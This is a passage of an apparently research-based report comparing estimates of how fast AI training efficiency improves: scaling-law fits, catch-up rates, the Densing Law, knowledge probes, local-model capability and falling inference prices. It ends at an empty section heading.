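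The experiments also leave out post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The MIT paper cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as about ten times more pretraining compute would have, though these models cost much more to run. Forethought expects the benefit to depend strongly on scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds at some of its attempts. It knows of no study that measures how the gain changes with compute. Such a study would be hard to design because the result also depends on the data and pretraining that came before.

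## Estimates from the training compute of released models

Released models reflect everything used to build them, including the post-training and large-scale methods that small experiments leave out. Estimates based on these models put the yearly gain in training efficiency anywhere from a factor of barely more than 1 to a factor of several hundred.

### Two statistical methods

Both methods need a release date, a training compute estimate and a performance score for each model. One adds a time term to a scaling law and finds the rate of improvement that best explains why later models perform better than their compute predicts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. The estimate includes everything the rest of the formula does not explain, so any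 error in the formula affects it.

In the other method, the researcher picks a level of performance, finds the first model to reach it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the catch-up rate. This method requires no theory of how compute affects performance, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models.

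### Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who used the first method. They collected over 400 language models and had enough information to use 231. Performance was the loss on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a much older test collection. In simplified form, they fitted

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

where t is time in years. Each parameter counts for more every year at rate a, and each training token at rate b. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. (They dropped E, the minimum loss, because their data could not pin it down.)

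The fitted values are about 0.06 for a and 0.9 for b, so a token became worth roughly 2.5 times as much each year and a parameter only 6% more. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero, because the data fit nearly as well if the gains are attributed to parameters instead of tokens. The sum of the two rates is much better determined, and it implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). That is a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3), which later work usually rounds to three.

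The interval assumes that one formula is correct. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gave nearly the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Efficiency would grow 256-fold a year at the short end of that interval and 1.6-fold a year at the long end.

Growth in training compute contributed more to progress than better methods did. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold, while efficiency, by extrapolation, grew about 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and attributed 60% to 95% of progress to larger models and datasets. No pair of models in their data shows a compute saving near 22,000-fold, because nobody built a very large model with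 2014 methods.

As a check, they drew trend lines through the models that matched each of three older models with the least training compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's performance, 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's, equivalent to yearly efficiency gains of 1.7, 4.1 and 3.3 times. On average, these estimates agree with the main result, but they vary by more than a factor of two depending on the model being matched.

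Ho and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer agrees less well with other evidence. They estimated that switching to it from earlier designs was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, while the MIT experiments found a factor of 352 for a 2023 compute budget. Ho and colleagues assumed that the switch cuts the loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, so their model could capture little of an advantage that grows with compute.

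### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the quality of methods varies between developers and influences how much compute and data they choose to use.

If the companies with the most text also have the best methods, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole effect to the text. It then overestimates the value of scale and underestimates the rate of progress. The bias can also run the other way. A company with much better methods may beat its rivals with a modest amount of text and have no reason to buy more. The formula then underestimates the value of text and overestimates the rate of progress.

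Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real models' dates and dataset sizes and a true gain of 45% a year. The fitted gain was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Controlled experiments, in which developers' choices cannot affect the result, suggest that the published rate is too high. They give an exponent β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Because the growth rate b is the time trend divided by β, a β nine times too small makes b nine times too large. With the experimental value, the yearly gain per token would fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.1-fold.

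Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where the two scaling laws have similar slopes. That is plausible, but nobody has redone the fit in a way that would settle the question. The threefold figure could therefore be far too high, or it could be too low if the richest developers have the best methods.

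### A common scale for benchmarks

Few developers now report their loss on old test collections, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

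C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta changed the size but kept the recipe, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

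That estimate comes from only twelve Llama models. The first two generations give gains of five and four times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A low k means extra compute does little for capability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. With the same data, estimating k from all models together gives 2.7 times a year instead of six, while a regression on compute and release date gives 20, about seven times as much.

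They also fitted lines through the models that used the least training compute. The estimated gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered this method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

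### MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher thought the simpler method deserved more trust. He works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His 2025 MIRI study, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, covers models from March 2023 to September 2025. It takes training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and performance scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks.

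Scher drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The table shows some of them.

| Index score | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 |
| 20 | 8.6-fold | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February to September 2025 |
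| 50 | 2.1-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 60 | 5.7-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median line gives 16 times a year. An average on the logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gives 57, which he rounds to 60. He gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where each line connects just two models released less than two months apart. But he gave the line at 45 about the same weight as most others, and leaving it out would lower the average to about 25.

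That line starts with Grok 3, which took a lot of compute to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, and training methods did not improve that much in a week. In later discussion, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell from 57 to 44. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that this was a large drop for what was probably the effect of one model.

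The critic also suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with inefficient models and one for catching up with the best work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is difficult because those companies rarely disclose their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for instance, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it isn't in the dataset. Including it would have made the line at 45 less steep.

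Errors in the compute estimates can also inflate the measured rate. The method picks the model with the least training compute at each step, so it also picks models whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of the study gave rates as high as 200-fold a year until Scher corrected a few such entries.

Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, which is lower than his headline estimate. He gave some weight to the prices users pay, which have fallen more slowly by some measures. His critic still thought the study overestimated progress, but agreed that the catch-up rate was well above three times a year.

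### Catching up and advancing the frontier

A high catch-up rate does not mean that the best models would improve as quickly if training budgets stopped growing. Scher says explicitly that he measured only the catch-up rate. The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened with different budgets. Ho, Denain and colleagues centrally estimate that better methods and data alone would have raised frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with an actual rise of 0.55.

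Followers have several advantages over the company that reaches a capability first:

- They can train on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the original BERT for about 3% of its training compute. A dataset that lists only the smaller model's compute records a 33-fold gain, but distillation could not have produced a better model than any that existed.
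- They know the goal is achievable, and often roughly how. A developer that has seen a working reasoning model can skip many of the experiments that led to it.
- They can prepare for the tests. The first model to reach a score may predate some of the benchmarks, while later developers can train for those tasks or accidentally include the questions in their training text.

Benchmark tuning is probably not the main reason for the high rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' estimated capability on benchmarks AI companies report with their capability on benchmarks the companies ignore. The difference equaled about two or three months of progress and could have been chance. But the test covered only 19 benchmarks and would miss tuning that affected both groups.

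Longer answers may also explain some of the measured fall in training compute. Scher offers two of Alibaba's models as a sanity check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with an eleventh of the training compute, a rate of about 47 times a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about seven times as many tokens on the index. Those extra tokens add to the cost of using the model, which offsets some of the saving in training. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, because even a long answer is cheap compared with what an attacker could afford. It matters more for estimating the total cost of useful work.

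### Testing a forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. In the discussion, the critic predicted that a year later the model that scored 65 with the least training compute would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall.

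Nobody can now check these forecasts against the original index, because Artificial Analysis has changed it, and a score of 65 is far harder to reach than it was in 2025. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, a small Alibaba model from April 2026, scores 32 on version 4.1.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* but only 19 on version 4.3 in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. Kimi K3, a much stronger model, scores only 44 in *Kimi K3 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*.

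A fair substitute question is whether any model has matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Matching it is no longer impressive, since it has fallen from 10th of 142 models on release to 100th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*.

*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that this 27-billion-parameter model came within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters in August. It very likely beats DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but it probably took too much compute to confirm the forecast. If it uses all its parameters for each token, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for only 1.9 trillion training tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and training the newer model on that many would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

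Qwen3.6 35B A3B is a better candidate because it has only about 3 billion active parameters. Scher estimated that training the similar Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Qwen3.6 35B A3B took the same amount and matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the training compute needed for that capability fell fivefold in six and a half months, or about 18-fold a year. But both conditions are guesses, and this rate too is calculated from only two models. The forecast looks reasonable to within a factor of a few, though none of these scores confirms it.

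### Anson Ho's 2026 review

Anson Ho, who led both statistical papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The estimates he collected ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. His own guess, which counted all training compute including post-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day.

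| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with time | 3 | 1.5 to 64, recalculated with newer data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability, compute and model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Lines through the cheapest models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
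| Anson Ho | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Ho argues that the gain is at least several times a year because different approaches all support that conclusion. Most of the estimates use overlapping data, much of it from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho also gives an example that doesn't depend on an elaborate fit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Comparing that improvement with the effect of compute on other GPT models' scores gives a gain of two to five times a year.

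Later publications have mostly reused these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year. In October, Tadepalli took his rates from existing literature and noted that they differed by an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* lists no newer estimate of the overall rate. The main new measurement is Patel and Han's experimental figure of 1.57 times a year, from September.

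### Better data as the main source of the gain

Ho was suspicious of his own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times as efficient. That is hard to believe because the two models' designs are so similar. The retraining records are another reason for doubt. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-2 would have fallen by a factor of ten million in seven years, but Karpathy's result implies a factor of only about 94 after accounting for cheaper chips. GPT-2 is tiny, so improvements that save more compute in larger runs could explain part of the difference.

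Ho's other explanation is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few recent algorithms have had a massive effect. His exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and a new intermediate stage of training, though both depend heavily on their datasets. In his experience, better data matters far more than most other changes, including the Muon optimizer.

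Developers' spending supports this view. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. They have also moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at tasks they want models to do well. Capabilities kept improving in the year before his review even though training compute grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than methods whose advantage depends on larger training runs.

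Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a rate of five times a year with distilled models in the data and six times a year without them. If synthetic data and distillation had produced most of the gain, removing those models should have lowered the rate. Some distilled models probably stayed in the sample, because companies often don't disclose distillation, but Ho still wasn't convinced that better data could account for the full rate.

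Patel and Han's experiment is clearer evidence that data contributed more, since newer datasets saved more compute than newer training recipes did. But in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* they warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Many design changes keep large runs stable or let them fit in memory. Small experiments show almost no benefit from such changes because the small model would have trained without them, but a frontier developer might not be able to use its compute at all without them.

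## Capability per parameter in released models

By the best-known estimate, the model size needed for a given benchmark score falls about elevenfold a year, while by a common estimate the training compute needed falls threefold. Developers achieved part of the reduction in size by training small models on far more text. As a result, the newest 8-billion-parameter model costs much more to train than its 2023 counterpart, even though computing has become cheaper.

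### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues call their trend the Densing Law, because it describes how fast capability density rises. To measure density, they first trained a family of small reference models, which have a density of 1 by definition. From these they fitted a formula that predicts the loss on benchmark questions from a model's size N and its training tokens D:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula without the minimum loss E. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that turns the loss into a benchmark score:

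S = d + c / (1 + e^(γ(L − l)))

The score stays near d, the guessing level, while the loss is high. As the loss falls, the score climbs steeply around a loss of l and then levels off near c + d. Xiao and colleagues fitted this curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters fairly well.

A released model is rated by running both formulas backwards. Its benchmark score gives a loss, and the loss gives the size of a reference model that would get the same score. Dividing this effective size by the model's actual size gives its density, ρ. The calculation assumes every reference model is trained on one trillion tokens.

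Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so it performed like a reference model less than a tenth of its size. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM3 4B, two small models from 2024, reached about 3. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open-weight models of its time, but smaller ones had higher densities.

The law describes only the densest models at each date. Xiao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their density:

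ln ρ_max = At + B

Here t is the number of days since the first Llama was released. One version of the preprint gives A as 0.0073, so density doubles every 95 days. Another version, which covers 29 models, gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives the doubling time in the published version as 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows about 11-fold a year (2^(12/3.5)). A 95-day doubling time would mean about 14-fold growth a year, so a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference after a few years.

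Xiao and colleagues also used MMLU scores to extend the trend back to GPT-3. Density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and about every 95 days afterwards. They attribute the speedup to the extra investment that followed ChatGPT and to the spread of good open-weight models, which let researchers with few chips contribute.

The corollary on hardware, the 88-day doubling mentioned earlier, combines the growth in density with an estimate that the computing power available from chips at a given price doubles every 2.1 years. Chips contribute little to the result. With the journal's rate for density and Epoch AI's 49% a year for chips, the largest effective model size a user could run for a given price would grow about 16-fold a year, compared with 11-fold on unchanged hardware.

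### A trillion tokens for every reference model

Because the reference models are all trained on one trillion tokens, a developer can raise a model's measured density just by training it on more tokens. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, and improves nothing else. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, it has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens. Its density is therefore 2.9, about as high as the densest models of 2024, but training it took 5.2 times as much compute as training the reference model it matches.

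The measure also becomes unstable for large models. By the same formula, no model trained on one trillion tokens, however large, could match a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion, so Llama 3.1 405B would have infinite density. Xiao and colleagues' own constants, which describe a different loss, give a finite density. But even with them, when a model's loss is close to the lowest achievable with one trillion tokens, a tiny improvement in its score greatly increases its effective size.

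More text can't explain most of the trend, though. Going from one trillion to 15 trillion tokens accounts for a 2.9-fold increase in density, but density rose at least 30-fold between the first Llama and the best small models of 2024. The first Llama's very low score also suggests that the reference models learned from much better text than it did, or text much closer to the benchmarks.

The fixed token count also changes how density converts into training compute. The earlier square-root derivation assumed that a reference model twice as large is trained on twice as much text, and so needs four times the compute. Here it is trained on the same trillion tokens and needs only twice the compute. For a model of constant size, the matching reference model therefore needs 10.8 times as much compute each year. If the number of tokens per parameter grows 3.1-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, the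 model's own training compute also grows 3.1-fold. Training efficiency then improves about 3.5-fold a year (10.8 divided by 3.1), close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8.

The agreement is encouraging but may be partly coincidence, because the Densing Law describes only the densest models, while the 3.1 figure covers open-weight models in general.

### Better data, distillation and post-training

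Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mostly to more and better training data. They rated only base models to exclude the effects of post-training, but this doesn't fully exclude them because many developers now mix instruction-style examples into the pretraining data, and some of these may resemble the benchmark questions.

Post-training can raise capability per parameter at very low cost. Epoch AI compiled a table that includes several models with 33 billion parameters and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1-32B, which scored 60%. They trained the Qwen model further on only 1,000 worked solutions, which took less than half an hour on 16 H100s. DeepSeek got 62% from a Qwen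 model of the same size by training it on outputs from DeepSeek's much larger R1.

The very low training cost of s1-32B excludes the cost of the Qwen model and of the Google Gemini model that supplied the solutions. Because such models write long answers, Xiao and colleagues propose a version of density that compares the number of operations used to answer instead of the number of parameters.

Shrinking or distilling a larger model doesn't always produce a denser one. Xiao and colleagues compared several smaller models with the larger ones they were made from. Gemma 2 9B was denser than its 27-billion-parameter parent, but Gemma 2 2B and three models derived from Llama 3.1 8B were less dense than theirs. The researchers suspect that developers trained the less dense models too little after shrinking them.

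### Training an 8-billion-parameter model

Training on the extra text takes more compute, as Meta's Llama models show. The table estimates training compute for the smallest model in each of the first three generations, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and adds Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as a more recent case. The developers reported the MMLU scores, which are for the base models.

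| Model | Release | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | February 2023 | 1 trillion | 150 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 300 | 8.1 × 10^22 | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4,400 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 77% |

Qwen3 8B used 44 times as much training compute as Llama 1 7B, released a little over two years earlier, but is only about a fifth larger. Over that period, the computing power a dollar could buy slightly more than doubled, according to Epoch AI's chip data. A developer buying typical chips at each date would therefore have paid about 21 times as much for the Qwen3 run as for the Llama run. At the rent and utilisation assumed earlier for Chinchilla, the Qwen3 run would cost about $4 million, three times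 as much as training Chinchilla, a model nearly nine times the size of Qwen3 8B.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had trained on about 400 tokens of text per active parameter, or 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Qwen3 8B, an extreme case, had trained on 11 times as many tokens per parameter as that. Small models are overtrained the most because doubling their text costs relatively little, and a company can use the same text for every model it trains.

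Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, and Chinchilla, from 2022, score within one point of each other on MMLU. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but took 23% more compute to train. The comparison therefore shows a large gain in capability per parameter, but no reduction in the compute used to reach that score.

By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer with 2022 methods could have matched the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens by training a 33-billion-parameter model on 0.66 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla's training took 4.5 times as many operations. If equal MMLU scores mean equally good models, then better methods and data had made Meta's training 4.5 times as efficient in 25 months, or about 2.1 times a year. This estimate rests on one pair of models, and the formula is unreliable for such heavy overtraining,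 but the result is at the lower end of the usual estimates.

The Densing Law gives developers a reason to limit overtraining. If a model half the size will match theirs in three or four months, they have little time to earn back a large training cost. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise against simply adding more training text and recommend looking for more efficient ways to raise density.

### Obscure facts

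A small model can learn to reason better, but it may have much less room to improve in how many facts it can remember. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out from other knowledge. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. Harder ones ask when a little-known university was founded, or what a computer scientist with a few dozen citations works on.

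Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He assigned each question to the level of the smallest model that could answer it, and put the questions that none could answer in the hardest level. He discarded questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This favours questions on which larger models do better, so some of the close relationship he found between size and knowledge may come from the way he built the test.

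Among 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 16 percentage points more correct answers. Li then added release dates for 100 models, from September 2023 to June 2026. Models of a given size gained 1.6 points a year (with a 95% interval from a slight loss to a gain of 4), compared with the roughly 15 points a year expected if knowledge followed the Densing Law.

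Li repeated the analysis with published scores on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows how much open-weight models of the same size improved each year.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning and knowledge | 25 | 10 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and some reasoning | 30 | 7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.4 |
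| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 1 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, almost the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has five times as many parameters. On MMLU-Pro, which depends less on reasoning, Hunyuan 4B scored 52% and gpt-oss-20b scored 74%.

Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) disagree in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They write that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, and that models of a given size did improve greatly on tests such as MMLU. Li showed only that, at a fixed size, newer open-weight models did not do noticeably better on his questions.

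They checked Li's first version by rerunning his code, and that narrower finding held up in every test. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the models Li had used to sort the questions, and changed the scoring. But they also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li has since revised the scoring and removed faulty questions, and his estimate is now 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

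Even the revised result allows for slow progress. At the upper end of Li's interval, converted into parameters, a model could match the factual knowledge of one 1.8 times its size from a year earlier. Refusals could also hide some improvement, because Li counts them as wrong answers. He found that newer versions of some models refuse more often, and if open-weight models have become more cautious too, they may know more than their scores suggest. Neither the uncertainty in Li's estimate nor the effect of refusals comes close to 11-fold a year.

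Benjamin and Lawrence also call the Densing Law itself "very suspect". They object that Xiao and colleagues measured density against tiny models of their own, ignored some obvious alternative explanations and used statistical methods that made the result look more certain than it was. They don't give details of the statistical complaint, so it is hard to judge. They also question why the law counts parameters at all, since developers could produce the same trend by training small models with ever more compute. The Llama and Qwen figures partly support this objection. Extra compute clearly raised the density of small models, but the comparison with Chinchilla suggests that better methods and data did too.

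### Bits per parameter

Experiments on memory suggest why factual knowledge scales with model size. Li cites one in which models trained on invented facts could store about 2 bits per parameter, and another that used a different method and found about 3.6. Benjamin and Lawrence add that the first experiment gave a figure of 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models. They also point out that a model that stores each parameter in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of information per parameter.

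At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 2 to 3.6 gigabytes of facts, however well it is trained. A university's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any year in the past five centuries, and the model must also learn which university the year belongs to. It also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning. Another study that Li cites estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

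These limits rule out a Densing Law for pure recall. If the size needed for a fixed capability shrank 11-fold every year, a model with 70 million parameters would match today's 8-billion-parameter model in about two years. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could store only about 17 megabytes. It might reason as well as the larger model, but it would have to look up most of the facts. That is good enough for many uses, since a program can give the model a search engine, which Li's test did not provide.

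A mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Li found that the total count explained 67% of the variation in such models' scores and the active count 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think these figures exaggerate the difference, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to show much of a trend. But they agree that a model with 600 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, stores about as much knowledge as an ordinary 600-billion-parameter model.

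### Models on one graphics card or laptop

Memory is the main limit on which models people can run at home, so rising capability per parameter matters most there. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500. The small models trailed by 6 to 12 months. For example, a Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in late July 2025, just ahead of the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months earlier. In December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) again put the lag at a year or less.

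Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* offers some evidence for this. It used 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

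*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at five or more tokens per second. That laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 |
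| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 47 |

(The dip in March 2025 is a quirk of the selection, since the laptop could still run the better model from October.)

Density was only one reason for the improvement. Mixture-of-experts designs let the laptop run larger models at a usable speed, and storing parameters in fewer bits let more of them fit. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits only because a volunteer compressed most of its parameters to about 2 bits each, which reduced it to 81 gigabytes. The scores come from the full-precision versions. By the article's estimate, compression to 4 bits lowers scores by one to three points, with a slightly larger loss for the DeepSeek model.

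A better example of rising capability per parameter is Qwen3.6 27B. It scored 46 in April 2026 with fewer than half as many parameters as the Llama model that had scored 10. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 15 gigabytes, so it would also fit on Epoch AI's gaming card.

The article calls the rise from 10 to 47 a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and extrapolates to a score of about 75 in May 2027. This calculation doesn't work for index points, because a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The scale also keeps changing, as described earlier.

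The newest figures cover open-weight models of any size. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of 44 of those laptops, so its three-month lag is weak evidence of what people can run at home.

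A small model probably stores less knowledge than a much larger one, even when the two score about the same. Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched a DeepSeek model 63 times its size on the Artificial Analysis index in August, but by Li's calibration it would score about 29 percentage points lower than that model on the obscure questions.

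## What users pay for a fixed level of capability

A small model that matches a larger one is cheaper to run, so some of the rise in capability per parameter reaches users as lower prices. Developers publish these prices but usually keep training costs secret. Estimates of the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of capability range from about 3-fold to 900-fold. Much of the fall has little to do with training, so prices are only indirect evidence of how training has improved.

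### What goes into a price

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token. The price per token depends on how much arithmetic the model does, what the chips cost, how busy the seller keeps them and how much profit the seller takes.

Chinchilla needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At the 25% utilisation and $2.00 an hour assumed earlier for training, one chip would process 6.4 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.31 per million. The real cost would be higher, because utilisation is usually lower when serving users than in training. The overtrained model with half as many parameters would cost about $0.16 per million tokens. A company that switched to it could halve its price without better methods, although training the smaller model would have cost 30% more.

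Sellers can also serve the same model more cheaply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mentions several ways to do this, including speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large one checks them together. Such methods lower the price of a model even long after its training has finished.

METR (2026) defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least money needed for a model to reach a chosen score. It has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score at any price. Tracking the lowest value across models over time measures the access effect for users.

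### Benchmark costs from 2024 to 2025

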